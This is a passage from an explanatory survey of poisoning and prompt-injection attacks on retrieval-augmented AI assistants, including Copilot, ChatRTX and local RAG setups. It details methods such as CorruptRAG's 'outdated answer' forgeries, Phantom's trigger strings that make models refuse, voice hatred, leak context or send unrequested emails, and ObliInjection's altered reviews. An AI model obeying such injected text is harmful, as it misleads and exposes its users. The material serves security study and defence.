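Later evidence suggests that attacks on Copilot's summaries remained possible. Underhill (2026) reports in *Researchers Uncover New Phishing Risk Hidden Inside Microsoft Copilot* that researchers at the security company Permiso found that text in an email could manipulate Copilot's summary. In July 2026, Microsoft (2026) announced that Defender for Office 365 would detect and block prompt injections in email, with the protection on by default for certain subscriptions. It covers messages but not files on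 a shared drive. In guidance available in June 2026, Microsoft advises organisations to assume that indirect prompt injection is inevitable and to design their systems to contain it.

According to a Microsoft page from May 2026, new files on shared SharePoint sites enter the organisation's index daily, whereas the researchers saw answers change within minutes in their 2024 tests. Changes to a file already in the index take effect immediately, so screening files only on upload would miss an instruction added later. A file shared through a company-wide link enters only the personal indexes of people who open the link, so Eve would have to get Bob to open it or save her report on a site that he shares. The page does not give a time for removing deleted files.

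Stale permissions made the leak of confidential files possible. Most connections that bring companies' outside data into Microsoft 365 used to update permissions about once a day. In December 2025, Microsoft (2025) listed a change that allows more frequent updates.

Administrators can keep whole SharePoint sites out of Copilot's searches. Until recently, a file on such a site could still appear if the user had just viewed, edited or shared it. Microsoft scheduled this exception for removal in late July 2026. A company could exclude the sites where anyone can save a file, but Copilot would then also miss the legitimate documents stored there.

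## A fluent false document among true ones

Copilot presented Eve's plain forgery alongside the genuine report, and she succeeded only after adding a claim that her document overrode all others. In later experiments on question answering, however, one false document with no instruction in it often decided the answer, even when the model also read passages containing the true answer.

### From five false documents to one

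Zou and colleagues injected five documents per question, enough to fill every place in the top five. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* that this attack, PoisonedRAG, succeeded because of that majority. They ran 50 questions through a system with no injected documents and had GPT-4o-mini check whether each of the top five passages supported the correct answer. For most questions, fewer than three did, so five false documents would outnumber the true ones.

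PoisonedRAG then tested a single injected document per question. The models still gave the attacker's answer for 48% to 83% of questions, depending on the model, the dataset and the version of the attack. The attack therefore did not need false documents to be a majority of the retrieved passages. The small number of true passages probably helped, since often only one or two passages in the top five contradicted the false document.

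### Presenting the true answer as outdated

Zhang and colleagues' attack, CorruptRAG, raised success to between 84% and 98%. The attacker begins the document with the target question so that the system retrieves it. The attacker then states the true answer, dismisses it as outdated or wrong, and presents the false answer as the latest finding. Zhang and colleagues say this exploits language models' tendency to favor recent information. The injected document also explains why other sources disagree, which gives the model a reason to discount the genuine passages.

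The tests used 100 questions from each of three datasets (Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS-MARCO) and four OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5-Turbo to GPT-4o. A language model generated the false answers. The attacker had to know the true answer, which any user of the system can get by asking, but needed no access to the retriever or the model. The attack succeeded about as often when the model received 30 passages instead of five. The extra passages rank lower, so few of them may state the true answer.

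A text optimised for retrieval but containing no false claim produced the attacker's answer at most 10% of the time, so retrieval alone was not enough. An explicit command to give the false answer succeeded 64% to 95% of the time, less often than CorruptRAG on every model and dataset. A detector based on a language model caught 95% of the commands but only 10% of the CorruptRAG texts.

CorruptRAG is still a borderline case of a document without an instruction because, like Eve's claim of precedence, it includes guidance on how to treat other sources. The simpler version just joins the question to the two claims, so it reads awkwardly. A second version, in which another model rewrites the claims as a short connected passage, succeeded 85% to 97% of the time, so the attack did not depend on the awkward wording.

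### Questions with several steps

Some questions require several facts. To say where a film's director was born, a system must first identify the director. *One Shot Dominance* introduces AuthChain, an attack designed for such questions. It puts linked evidence for every step into one document and makes the document look authoritative, so that the model relies on it rather than on the genuine passages or its own knowledge. In tests on six models, AuthChain succeeded significantly more often than earlier attacks.

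Other studies have not found questions with several steps harder to attack. CorruptRAG did about as well on HotpotQA, which consists of such questions, as on the other two datasets, probably because each genuine passage contains only part of the answer, while the injected document contains all of it.

### Models that reason before they answer

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before answering, which might let them notice that one passage contradicts the rest. *AdversarialCoT* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a single document could mislead them anyway. The document imitates the target model's style of reasoning by going through the evidence, arguing against the true answer and concluding with the false one. After each attempt, for up to three rounds, a second language model reads the target's reasoning, finds the evidence that led the target to reject the false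 answer, and revises the document to rebut it.

The researchers used 100 questions from each of the same three datasets and retrieved five passages per question. The table shows the share of questions for which the model gave the attacker's answer, before and after the revisions.

| Model | MS-MARCO | Natural Questions | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 35% → 67% | 28% → 66% | 39% → 75% |
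| Qwen3 | 40% → 71% | 34% → 74% | 47% → 80% |
| GLM4.5 | 29% → 59% | 21% → 52% | 39% → 71% |

These rates combine retrieval and adoption. On MS-MARCO, for example, DeepSeek-R1 read the revised document for 90 of the 100 questions and adopted its answer for 67 of those.

Song and colleagues also compared an ordinary 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with one trained to reason. The reasoning model was much better at resisting commands but little better at resisting false evidence. A command to ignore the other passages worked on 65% of questions with the ordinary model and 32% with the reasoning model. PoisonedRAG's plain falsehood worked on 58% and 51%, and the imitation of reasoning worked on 72% and 74%.

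However, the attacker needs a lot of access. To revise the document, they must see the model's reasoning and the list of retrieved passages, and add new versions to the knowledge base. An employee who uses the company's assistant might have most of this access, but a customer would not. The documents were also partly specific to the model. In 15 of 18 tests, they succeeded less often when the researchers used them on a different model from the one they were made for.

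### How much the extra work adds

In *RIPRAG*, Xi, Lv and colleagues (2026) tested a more recent model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. They trained a small language model to write false documents, rewarding it whenever the target system gave the attacker's answer. The attacker learns nothing about the system's components but has to inject documents and ask questions repeatedly during training.

Several of these studies also ran PoisonedRAG with one document, which gives a common baseline.

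| Study | Model | PoisonedRAG, one document | New attack, one document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Four OpenAI models | 48–83% | 84–98% |
| Song and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 58% | 72% |
| Song and colleagues | Qwen-7B, trained to reason | 51% | 74% |
| Xi and colleagues | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 12–46% | 35–56% |

The rows are not directly comparable because the studies used different retrievers and judged success differently. Within each row, the new attack did better than the baseline. The plain falsehood was least successful on DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, but a document written specifically to mislead that model still worked for at least a third of the questions.

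### Checking the figures for SilentRetrieval

*SilentRetrieval* (Qian, 2026) describes an attack designed to make the false document hard to notice. It takes the genuine passage that ranks first for a question and changes some of its words while keeping it fluent. A language model then adds a sentence that works the false claim into the passage in the same style. The resulting document reached the top ten for 84.6% of 3,452 questions from Natural Questions. Llama-2-7B-Chat endorsed the false answer 57.5% of the time, as judged by GPT-4.

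The first figure overstates how often the model received the document, because the model was given only the top five passages, which included the document for 76.8% of questions. The collection also had only 361,000 passages. In a sampled test with 21 million, the document reached the top ten for 74.2% of questions, and the model endorsed the false answer for 41.5%.

A more serious problem with the endorsement rate is that the judge still recorded an endorsement for 21.3% of questions when Qian left out the sentence with the false claim. An older attack that aims only at retrieval scored 38.4% in the same set-up, but Zhang and colleagues measured 1% to 10% for it on OpenAI's models. Qian calls the 21.3% incidental but does not explain how the model came to endorse a specific false answer that the attacker had not supplied. If these figures are taken at face value, the sentence with the false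 claim accounts for about 36 of the 57.5 percentage points in the endorsement rate.

The models were old as well. Qian tested four, including GPT-3.5-Turbo and Mistral-7B, and found endorsement rates of 48.6% to 57.5%, but acknowledges that stronger models were not tested. The attack also requires white-box access to a retriever. When Qian optimised the documents on one retriever and used them against five others, the average endorsement rate was 39.3%.

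Ten people with research experience in language processing then rated 600 documents, 150 of each of four kinds, for fluency and suspiciousness. They flagged 22 of the SilentRetrieval documents (14.7%) and 11 of the genuine ones (7.3%). If the two kinds were equally suspicious, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 6% of the time (p ≈ 0.064), so the result narrowly misses the usual 5% threshold for significance. It does not show that people cannot tell the documents apart, since raters flagged twice as many false documents as genuine ones, and Qian accepts that a larger sample might confirm a real difference.

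The study better supports a narrower claim, that fluent documents attract much less suspicion than clumsy ones. The same raters flagged 56.7% of the PoisonedRAG documents. But they were judging whether a text looked suspicious, not whether its claim was true. A sales manager who knew the real figures could still reject a fluent report.

What a model learned in training can also protect it against a false document. Qian found that the attack tended to fail on well-established constants such as the speed of light, where the model kept to its training. Such cases accounted for about 18% of the attack's failures. A company's assistant lacks this protection when asked about last quarter's sales, because the true figure was not in the model's training data.

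### How one document reaches the top of a large collection

An injected document does not have to outscore millions of others. In a system that retrieves the top k passages, it has to beat only the genuine passage ranked k-th. If s_k(Q) is that passage's score for the question Q, the injected document D is retrieved when

Sim(f(Q), g(D)) > s_k(Q)

In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (USENIX Security 2026), Chang, Bao and colleagues call s_k(Q) the competition level. They used 11 collections of 26,000 to 8.8 million documents each, and injected one document for each of 100 questions per collection. The injected text was mostly a command unrelated to the question, and on its own it never reached the top five results.

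The researchers then put a short machine-optimised string in front of the command to bring the document's vector closer to the question's. Finding the string required querying the embedding model but not seeing its parameters, and cost about $0.21 per question with OpenAI's model. On seven of the collections, a string of five to ten tokens got the document into the top five almost every time. Harder collections required about 15 tokens, and the attack typically succeeded there more than 80% of the time.

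The attack's success depended on how closely the genuine documents matched the question, and the size of the collection made no visible difference. On NFCorpus, a medical collection, the competition level averaged about 0.64 and the attack never failed. On MS-MARCO, it averaged 0.75 for the questions where the attack succeeded and up to 0.82 where it failed. Qian, however, found that the top-ten rate fell from 86.4% to 74.2% as the collection grew from 100,000 to 21 million passages. The two results are compatible if a larger collection helps mainly by adding passages that match the question well. In that case, a company would be better protected on a subject covered by dozens of files than on one covered by a single memo, however many files it had in total.

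A false report on the question's subject has an advantage in retrieval over Chang's commands, and attackers often copy the question into it as well. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, copying the question put the document in the top five results for at least 98% of questions with most settings. It worked much less well for Chang and colleagues, succeeding only about 20% of the time on one collection of long arguments. One reason is that the vector represents the whole text, so unrelated material moves it away from the question. Related material can do this too: when Qian added the false sentence to a first-ranked passage without first adjusting the passage, the passage stayed in the top ten for only 38.2% of questions.

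Chang and colleagues also ran a short test in which the injected document contained a false fact instead of a command. With one such document per question, Llama-2-7B gave the false answer 58% of the time, whether the researchers got the document retrieved by copying the question or by using a string of just two tokens. If the model received the document in the remaining cases but did not use its claim, better retrieval methods would have helped little.

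Their strings often failed when the target used a different embedding model from the one the attacker had optimised them for. The tests also left out hybrid search, which combines vector search with keyword matching, and reranking, in which a second model rescores the results. Xi and colleagues included both, and their single document still succeeded on 49% to 55% of questions with DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp.

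### Truthful passages that favour one side

An attacker may not need to say anything false. In *Epistemic Bias Injection*, Wu and Saxena (2025) study passages that are meant to be factually correct but support only one side of a disputed question. If the question is whether to tighten carbon regulations, the injected passages might focus on lost manufacturing jobs. The AI's answer can then become less favourable to regulation without containing anything a fact-checker would reject.

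A shift of this kind is harder to measure than a wrong answer, because there is no correct opinion to compare with. Wu and Saxena begin by having a language model write eight passages on the question from different points of view. An embedding model turns each into a vector. Since all eight passages cover the same subject, the researchers assume that the vectors differ mainly by stance. They use principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the direction in which a set of points varies most, and treat that direction as running from one side of the debate to the other. The polarization score of a text d is its position along this direction:

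PS(d) = u · E(d)

where E(d) is the text's vector and u is a vector of length one in the chosen direction. The bias caused by an attack is the change in the answer's score:

bias = PS(answer after the attack) − PS(answer before the attack)

This definition measures only how far the attacker has moved the answer from where it was, so no one has to decide what a neutral answer would be.

To check that the score reflects stance, the researchers had GPT-5.2 rate 350 passages on a seven-point scale from opposition to support. The average rank correlation with the polarization score was 0.91, where 1 would mean identical ordering. This agreement is strong, but both measures are automated. The attacker also uses the score to choose the most extreme passages, and the researchers use the same score to measure the result. A change in the answer's score could partly reflect borrowed style or vocabulary,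 and the score has no unit that would show how far a reader's opinion might move.

The main test used 452 controversial questions and 4,662 Wikipedia pages. The system retrieved five passages, and the attacker injected one, five or ten. Answers from Llama-3-8B, a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and GPT-4.1 shifted by similar amounts, and the shift grew with the number of injected passages.

The way the score works helps to explain why the number matters. If m of the k retrieved passages are injected, the average score of what the model reads changes by

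(m / k) × (a − b)

where a is the average score of the injected passages and b that of the genuine passages they displaced. One passage among five can therefore produce only a fifth of the change that five would. Nothing forces the answer to follow this average, but Wu and Saxena found that it tended to do so across their questions. Slant in these tests behaved somewhat like a star rating, where one extreme contribution has a limited effect. A false fact can win outright with one document, because the model has to choose between answers.

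The evidence that the passages are truthful is also limited. Wu and Saxena instructed a model to write accurately, then ran an automatic fact-checker on each sentence. The checker had too little information to judge nearly 70% of the sentences. Among the rest, it supported 73% to 79% of those in the injected passages and 63% of those in the genuine Wikipedia passages. By this measure, the injected passages were at least as accurate as Wikipedia, but the checker is unreliable and often marks a sentence as false when it lacks the context.

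The attack was weaker when the question left less room for opinion. For the Wikipedia questions, at least 86% of the injected passages were both highly relevant and clearly one-sided. For a set of Reddit discussions, whose questions were narrower, only 44% to 50% met both criteria.

### What carries over to summaries

Most of these experiments ask one question with a short answer, and the attack succeeds if the model gives the false answer instead of the true one. A summary can include both, as when Copilot reported both rising and falling sales. This makes it easier for a false claim to appear in the output but harder for it to displace the true one. Even in Qian's short-answer results, the false answer appeared in 68.9% of outputs, but the judge counted only 57.5% of outputs as endorsing it.

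The results probably carry over best when someone asks a company's assistant to summarise what the files say about a narrow subject. Few of the retrieved passages may contain the relevant figure, and a claim that an earlier figure is outdated would sound just as plausible. None of the studies measured this directly, and Qian lists long summaries among the untested uses.

Chang and colleagues ran the closest test, on the email archive of the energy company Enron. An AI agent answered ten common questions about a user's correspondence, and the attacker planted one email for each question. The agent retrieved the planted email almost every time, but the email's command to give a set answer worked in at most 16% of runs with GPT-4o and 4% with the smaller GPT-4o-mini. A believable false figure might work better, since it would fit the request and give the agent no command to reject.

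Product reviews differ more from the experiments, because a false review may face dozens of contradicting ones instead of one or two. CorruptRAG's results were stable with 30 passages, but most of those passages may not have stated the true answer, so the results may not hold for reviews. Reviewers also describe their own experiences, so one buyer's complaint about a weak battery doesn't prove another's praise wrong, and a model can reasonably report both.

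Slant is closer to the risk for a review summary, since the attacker wants to change the emphasis and not a particular fact. But Wu and Saxena told their models to weigh the passages and reach their own conclusion, and explicitly not just to summarise them. A model asked to report the range of opinion might mention the injected view and keep the balance of the rest, or it might give that view more space than one passage deserves. To measure this, researchers would have to compare each view's share of the summary with its share of the reviews.

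## Assistants that search files on a user's own machine

A company that uses Copilot relies on Microsoft's servers. People who don't want to send their files to another firm can run a RAG system on their own computer, with an open model and a search index on the same disk. This keeps the files confidential but doesn't make them accurate. The retriever still searches everything in the folder, and the model writes its answer from whatever the retriever passes on.

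### How outside documents get into a private folder

ChatRTX, a demonstration program from the chip maker NVIDIA, is a RAG system of this kind. The user points it at a folder of text files, PDFs, Word documents or images and asks questions about them. NVIDIA promises on its Polish product page, *Twój spersonalizowany chatbot AI*, that the content stays private because the chatbot runs on the user's own machine.

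That promise covers data leaving the computer, but injected text arrives in incoming files, and the risk depends on which folders the assistant indexes. An attacker has almost no way to reach an assistant that indexes only the user's own notes. A downloads folder mostly holds other people's work, such as invoices, manuals and email attachments. In a synchronised folder, a colleague's new file can appear on everyone's disk before anyone has opened it. If the assistant indexes an inbox, anyone who knows the address can add to the knowledge base. When Chang's group planted emails in the Enron archive, the agent retrieved them almost every time but seldom followed the instructions in them.

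The software itself can have weaknesses. Trail of Bits's *Auditing the Ask Astro LLM Q&A app* (2024) found four issues in an open-source RAG chatbot that could lead to poisoned answers, inaccurate loading of documents or an outage. In August 2026, Oasis Security disclosed a more serious flaw in NemoClaw, another NVIDIA product. According to NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case*, one malicious web page could take over a model service it could reach on a user's computer and plant lasting hidden instructions in the model, without using a document. There were no reports of exploitation at the time of the disclosure.

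Running an assistant locally helps the attacker in one respect. Anyone can download the same program and open model, so an attacker can test the document on a copy, with white-box access to the model, before sending it. The operator of a hosted service can keep its model's parameters private, screen uploads and give every customer a new filter at once. People who run an assistant on their own machine usually have nobody to provide these protections.

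### Phantom and its trigger words

An attacker who emails a document to a stranger doesn't know what the stranger will later ask. This is a problem for blocker documents like those Shafran and colleagues made, because each contains a copy of one question and affects only that question. Phantom, an attack from 2024, requires the attacker to guess only a single word or name, such as a brand or a celebrity that people often ask about. The retriever fetches the injected document when a question contains this trigger. It should leave the document out for other questions, so the assistant works normally.

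The attacker therefore wants a text whose vector is very similar to those of questions with the trigger and much less similar to those of questions without it. In the notation of the previous section, where s_k(Q) is the score of the k-th genuine passage, the injected document D should satisfy

Sim(f(Q), g(D)) > s_k(Q) for every question Q with the trigger

Sim(f(Q), g(D)) < s_k(Q) for every question Q without it

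Simply repeating the trigger does not achieve this. The Phantom team tried it with "xbox", "netflix" and "lebron james", and the document never reached the top five, because the retriever compares the meaning of whole texts rather than just counting words. The team instead used a search program that replaces tokens one at a time to find a string that meets both conditions. Longer strings worked far better. The document missed the top five for 82% of questions about Xbox with the shortest string tested, and for none with the longest.

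Some words cannot work as triggers for a given retriever. If the score needed to reach the top five were the same for every question, the two conditions would require a flat boundary in the space of vectors that separates questions containing the trigger from all others. A word makes a good trigger if adding it moves a question's vector far enough in a consistent direction. The team tested this on 198 words. For each word, they measured the distance between the average vectors of 50 questions with it and 50 without it, then ran the attack. The attack worked more than once for about half of the words, and the distance predicted fairly well which ones, especially when it was very large or very small. An attacker can therefore choose a promising trigger by running only the embedding model from the victim's system.

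The attack depends much more on the retriever than on the contents of the folder. Documents made for Contriever reached the top five only 16% of the time with a retrained version of that retriever, and never with two other retrievers. But a document prepared with MS-MARCO questions also reached the top five every time on Natural Questions, a different collection. The attacker has to know or guess which retriever the victim uses, but does not need to see the victim's files. This makes the attack better suited to private folders than one that must be tuned to the documents already there.

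### What Phantom made the models write

The retrieval string only gets the document to the model. The rest of the document is a command stating what the attacker wants and, for models that ignore the command, a second optimised string to make them comply. The main tests used MS-MARCO, with five passages per question. For each trigger, the team chose 25 real user questions containing it and repeated the experiment three times.

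One goal was to make the assistant refuse to answer, and another was to make it express a hostile opinion of whatever the trigger named. The triggers for refusal were "iphone", "netflix" and "spotify", and those for hostility were "amazon", "lebron james" and "xbox". The table averages the results over the three triggers for each goal.

| Model | Refusals without attack | Refusals under attack | Hostile answers under attack |
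|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 51% | 91% | 86% |
| Gemma 7B | 55% | 77% | 83% |
| Vicuna 7B | 21% | 95% | 86% |
| Llama 3 8B | 12% | 83% | 90% |

The figures for hostile answers show the attack's effect more clearly than the refusal figures, because no model gave a hostile answer without the attack. The refusal figures include questions that the model would have declined anyway. Gemma 7B, for example, refused 57% of the Spotify questions without an injected document and 67% with one, so the attack added only about ten percentage points.

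A plain command was enough to make all four models refuse. The team suggests this was easy because RAG systems already tend to decline when unsure. The command was also enough to produce hostile answers from Gemma 2B and Llama 3, but the other two models needed the second string, which raised the success rate by about 38 percentage points on average. On Vicuna, the command alone produced hostile answers to 17% of the questions about LeBron James, and adding the string raised this to 81%.

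Some hostile answers were still useful. Llama 3 tended to output a statement of hatred for the subject and then answer the question anyway, as when it correctly reported that LeBron James had won four championships. Gemma 7B more often followed the statement of hatred with one that it did not know the answer. All of these responses count as successful attacks, but they would hardly fool anyone. The team chose a goal that is easy to measure, whereas a business that wanted to harm a rival would prefer mild, plausible criticism. These tests do not show how often a triggered document could produce such criticism.

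Some goals were harder to achieve, and no model insulted or threatened the user on command alone. After a much longer search, the team got Vicuna to insult people in 52% of trials with questions about BMW, and Llama 3 to threaten them in 28%. Another document contained an instruction for Llama 3 to send an email the user had not requested, using an email function described in the model's prompt. Llama 3 sent it in 64% of trials, and in 55% without the second string.

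The larger commercial models of the time followed the injected command less often. When the document contained a command but no second string, GPT-3.5 Turbo refused 51% to 68% of questions, depending on the trigger, and GPT-4 refused 11% to 25%. The team does not report how often these two models refused without the attack, so the attack may not have caused all of these refusals. Documents optimised for one small model were also much less effective on another. For example, those made for Gemma 7B worked on Vicuna in 23% to 47% of trials.

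All of these models are now old, and large hosted models have replaced them in most serious uses. But a local assistant has to run on the user's own hardware, so it is more likely to use a small model. The attacks have also developed. Phantom prepares a document first for the retriever and then for the model. Joint-GCG, an attack that Wang, Zhang and colleagues presented in 2026, optimises for both at once. An attacker with a copy of the victim's retriever and model could use this approach.

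### The test on ChatRTX

The Phantom team then tried the attack on ChatRTX, a program that people could install on their own computers. They ran it with its default settings on a desktop computer with a consumer graphics card. The language model was a compressed version of Mistral 7B, and it received the four best-matching documents. NVIDIA had not disclosed the retriever, so the team prepared the injected documents on Contriever and hoped they would also work on ChatRTX. The team used only a command, with no second string.

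In one experiment, researchers left ChatRTX's default collection of gaming articles in place and added a single file with "xbox" as the trigger. The file ranked first for questions that mentioned Xbox, and Mistral's answers began with a statement that it hated the console. One answer then gave the requested information, but in a hostile tone.

In the other experiment, the team replaced the default collection with roughly 50,000 emails from the Enron archive. The trigger was "credit", a common word in those emails, and the command was to reproduce the passages given to the model. ChatRTX responded normally to a question about finance that didn't contain the trigger. When a similar question contained "credit", it printed the entire retrieved context, including text from the emails.

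That result is less worrying for a single user on a private machine, because the emails appeared on the screen of the person who had asked the question, and that person already has access to them. An attacker would gain something only if the text reached someone else, which could happen if several people with different permissions shared one assistant, or if the assistant could send messages. The team showed in a separate test that a document could make Llama 3 send an unrequested email, but they did not combine the two steps on ChatRTX.

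The team published examples from ChatRTX but gave no success rates. It is also unclear why the documents worked so well with ChatRTX's undisclosed retriever when they did badly with most others in the team's own tests. ChatRTX may have used something close to Contriever. The small default collection may have helped in the Xbox case, since few of its passages would closely match any question, but this explanation is weaker for the collection of 50,000 emails.

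The team disclosed the attack to NVIDIA, which does not appear to have replied publicly. NVIDIA's *Security Bulletin* (2024) on ChatRTX came out in early May, before the Phantom paper, and covers flaws in the program's interface. SecurityWeek had reported other similar flaws, including one that let an attacker run malicious scripts in a user's browser. NVIDIA could fix such flaws with an update. Phantom exploits ChatRTX's intended behavior, which is to fetch the best-matching document and give it to the model, rather than a programming error.

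### A false revenue figure on a laptop

In March 2026, *Document poisoning in RAG systems*, published under the username aminerj, demonstrated an attack that used ordinary business prose rather than the long run of meaningless text visible in a Phantom document. aminerj put five documents into a local RAG system built on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. One was a financial summary that gave the company's revenue as $24.7 million. After aminerj added forged documents, the assistant reported $8.3 million. The demonstration ran on a single MacBook Pro without any cloud service, according to AI Minor News' *Polluting RAG Knowledge Sources!* (2026).

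The demonstration used three forged documents, as daily.dev also reports. They described the original figure as a known error and presented the lower figure as a correction that the chief financial officer had approved and the board had verified. The genuine summary had no such signs of authority. The model had the true figure in its input but still gave the false one. Eve and CorruptRAG used the same tactic.

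The attack succeeded 95% of the time, in what aminerj describes as the best case for the attacker. Three of the eight documents in the collection were forgeries. The model read three sources at once, and only one seems to have been genuine, so the false figure probably had a majority as well as a more convincing story. Checking documents as they arrived was the most effective of aminerj's defences and cut the rate to 20%. However, the forgeries were detectable partly because several similar documents arrived together and referred to one another, which would not happen with a single forgery. The experiments with CorruptRAG are better evidence that one document can be enough.

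Chang's group found that an injected document competes only with the passages that best match the question. If a collection grows by adding files on other subjects, an attacker therefore probably wouldn't need proportionally more forged documents, although aminerj says they would.

Another participant in the discussion suggested that a reasoning model might catch the contradiction. aminerj had not tested this but thought that having to compare the two figures might help. The results of Song's group suggest that it would not help much, since their reasoning model was not much better than their ordinary one at resisting plain falsehoods.

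### What a wrong answer costs

People use these assistants to save time, so any estimate of the harm has to be set against the time saved. The net value of one question is

V = s − c − pL

where s is the value of the time saved, c is the cost of checking the answer, p is the chance of a costly error that gets past the check, and L is the loss from such an error.

Suppose an answer saves $10 of someone's time, a proper check costs $8, and one unchecked answer in 1,000 leads to a $20,000 mistake. These figures are invented. If a check catches every error, the two options come to

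Unchecked: 10 − 0 − 0.001 × 20,000 = −$10

Checked: 10 − 8 − 0 = +$2

Without checking, the assistant loses $10 per question on average, but its user would not notice this from experience, because 999 out of 1,000 questions each gain the user $10. Checking makes the assistant worth using, though it takes up four-fifths of the saving.

The small gain disappears quickly if the checks are imperfect. If they catch a share d of the errors, the value of a checked answer is

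10 − 8 − (1 − d) × 20

which is positive only when d is above 90%. Checks that catch 70% of errors reduce the average loss from $10 to $4. That is better than not checking, but the user would be better off still without the assistant.

This calculation assumes that a person reading the files without help makes no mistakes. One commenter on aminerj's demonstration, altruios, pointed out that someone who knew nothing about where the documents came from could make the same error after reading the three forgeries. If so, only the additional risk counts against the assistant. Suppose reading by hand would lead to the $20,000 mistake once in 2,000 questions. The assistant's extra risk is then also one in 2,000, which costs $10 per question, and the unchecked assistant breaks even. aminerj replied that a human reader would probably notice the inconsistency and ask someone about it. A finance employee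 surely would, but a new employee in another department might not notice anything wrong.

The chance of an error is the hardest number to estimate. For errors that come from injected documents, it is itself a product:

p = P(attack) × P(success, given an attack) × P(the user acts on the answer)

The experiments described so far measured only the middle factor, the attack's success rate. They did not measure how often attackers plant documents in real collections, how often users check the answers, or what users' mistakes cost. An attack that succeeds 95% of the time in a laboratory could therefore cause a large expected loss per question or almost none. For example, if an attack succeeds 90% of the time and the user always acts on the answer, an unchecked assistant breaks even when about one question in 1,800 is under attack. If only one in 100,000 is under attack, the expected loss is 18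 cents, compared with a saving of $10.

Some of the risk also comes from honest mistakes. Another commenter, ineedasername, observed that any large organisation accumulates analyses that were once correct and others that were always wrong. aminerj agreed, and called the attack an extreme case of a problem in every large document store. A company can have good reason to check its assistant's answers even if nobody ever attacks it, since the check that exposes a forged revenue figure may also expose an outdated one.

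Users don't have to check every answer, though. Suppose that in the example above, all the risk lies in 50 of every 1,000 questions, and the user knows which ones. Checking only those costs $400 and leaves a net gain of $9,600, or $9.60 per question, provided the checks catch every error. Choosing which answers to check based on what depends on them is therefore far better than checking them all. This works less well when an answer becomes important later, as with Bob's memo.

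Random spot checks work poorly, especially against a document that affects answers only when a question contains a trigger. If the trigger appears in one question out of 200, someone who tests the assistant with 50 randomly chosen questions has a 78% chance of never using it, and would then conclude that the assistant was working properly. A sample gives some idea of how common ordinary errors are because they are spread over many questions, but an attacker chooses which question to target and will tend to choose one where a wrong answer matters.

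The average also doesn't show how many people one document can mislead. On a private computer it misleads one person, but in a company everyone who asks about the same subject may get the same false answer. Colleagues may then confirm it to one another, even though none of them has checked it independently of the assistant.

### Does the attacker already need a breach?

Several readers of the demonstration thought the danger was exaggerated. sidrag22 objected to aminerj that the attack requires a bad actor with critical access and an assistant that does not show its sources, and that such an assistant would be a flawed product anyway. skrebbel found the argument circular, since it amounted to saying that a compromised knowledge base is compromised. An intruder who can already write to a company's internal files may pose bigger threats than a manipulated assistant.

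aminerj answered that many systems load material automatically from web pages, news feeds and user uploads. Within a company, "write access" can mean permission to edit a wiki page or file a support ticket, if the assistant indexes those. One developer in the discussion, shanjai_raj7, wrote that their team had met the problem early on with a product that read emails, and had to add a detector because an email containing an instruction could look completely normal to a person.

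The objection holds for some collections but not others. If only the finance department can write to a folder of audited accounts, a forgery there does mean that someone has broken in or abused a position of trust. But a user can receive an email or download a supplier's brochure without any breach. aminerj argues in *RAG Poisoning* that corrupting the knowledge base is often more effective than attacking the model directly, because it requires no access to the model. This is true of an inbox, but much less so of the audited accounts.

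The objection also leaves out how much power an assistant can add to someone with limited access. Without Copilot, Bob might never have opened Eve's report. Companies let people add files on the assumption that a file will affect only those who choose to read it, but an assistant can use the file to answer someone who has never opened it.

Displayed sources are a better protection, but they have limits too. Eve could get Copilot to leave out its citation. Even when the link is there, a user who opens it will find the false $8.3 million figure in the forged document. MITRE's catalogue of attack techniques also includes *False RAG Entry Injection*, in which the attacker hides a fake document inside an ordinary one and the model treats the hidden part as a separate search result. MITRE notes that this gets past data monitoring tools and that nobody can delete the fake document directly.

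By the calculation above, if a quick look at the source costs $2 instead of the $8 for a full check, it would have to expose more than 60% of the costly errors for the assistant to be worth using. That seems possible for an answer that misquotes its source, or for a file with an obviously wrong author. It seems unlikely for a forged correction that names the chief financial officer, because the user would have to contact the finance department or consult the accounts, which amounts to a full check.

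Another commenter, SlinkyOnStairs, concluded that if users have to check the sources every time, the written answer is pointless and the program might as well show the original passages. Showing the passages is reasonable for important questions, and sidrag22 described something similar, a search function that finds passages by meaning. Because no model rewrites the passages, a command in one document can't change the text shown from another. A user who sees both revenue figures at least knows they conflict. But the forged passage may still rank first, and the user still has to decide which to believe.

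Someone searching their own files is in a better position to decide than Bob was. They usually know which documents they wrote and which came from a stranger, so a link to an unfamiliar attachment is a useful warning. They can also point the assistant at a folder of their own work and leave out their downloads. But then the assistant can't answer questions about the invoices, contracts and manuals that other people sent, which may be the documents they least want to read themselves.

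## One altered review among a hundred

A shop that summarises its reviews can't keep strangers' text out, as the owner of a private folder can, because strangers wrote all the reviews. Wang and colleagues at Duke University published the most direct test of what one stranger can do, an attack called ObliInjection, in December 2025. The attacker alters one of a hundred reviews of a product, and a model asked to summarise them writes "The product is useless!" instead.

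### What the attacker has to guess

Someone who posts a review knows little about the prompt it will end up in. Wang and colleagues assume the attacker doesn't know what the other reviews say, what order they will come in or how the shop words its instruction. The attacker knows only the product's public description and that a model will summarise the product's reviews. A shop might sort its reviews by date, but it could also shuffle them to make attacks harder.

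Order matters because most earlier attacks assumed that the injected text would come last, just before the model starts to write. ObliInjection replaces everything the attacker doesn't know with guesses. GPT-4o reads the product's description and invents 100 reviews in varied styles, along with a plausible instruction to summarise them. The attacker then looks for the altered review that works best on average when a program shuffles it among these stand-in reviews. In slightly simplified notation, the attacker wants the review x with the lowest value of

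L(x) = E[ −log P(r | s, π(R, x)) ]

where r is the sentence the attacker wants, s is the guessed instruction, R is a random selection of stand-in reviews, and π puts them and x in a random order. P is the probability that the model writes r after reading all this, and E is the average over selections and orders. L(x) is called a loss because it rises as the attacker's sentence becomes less likely.

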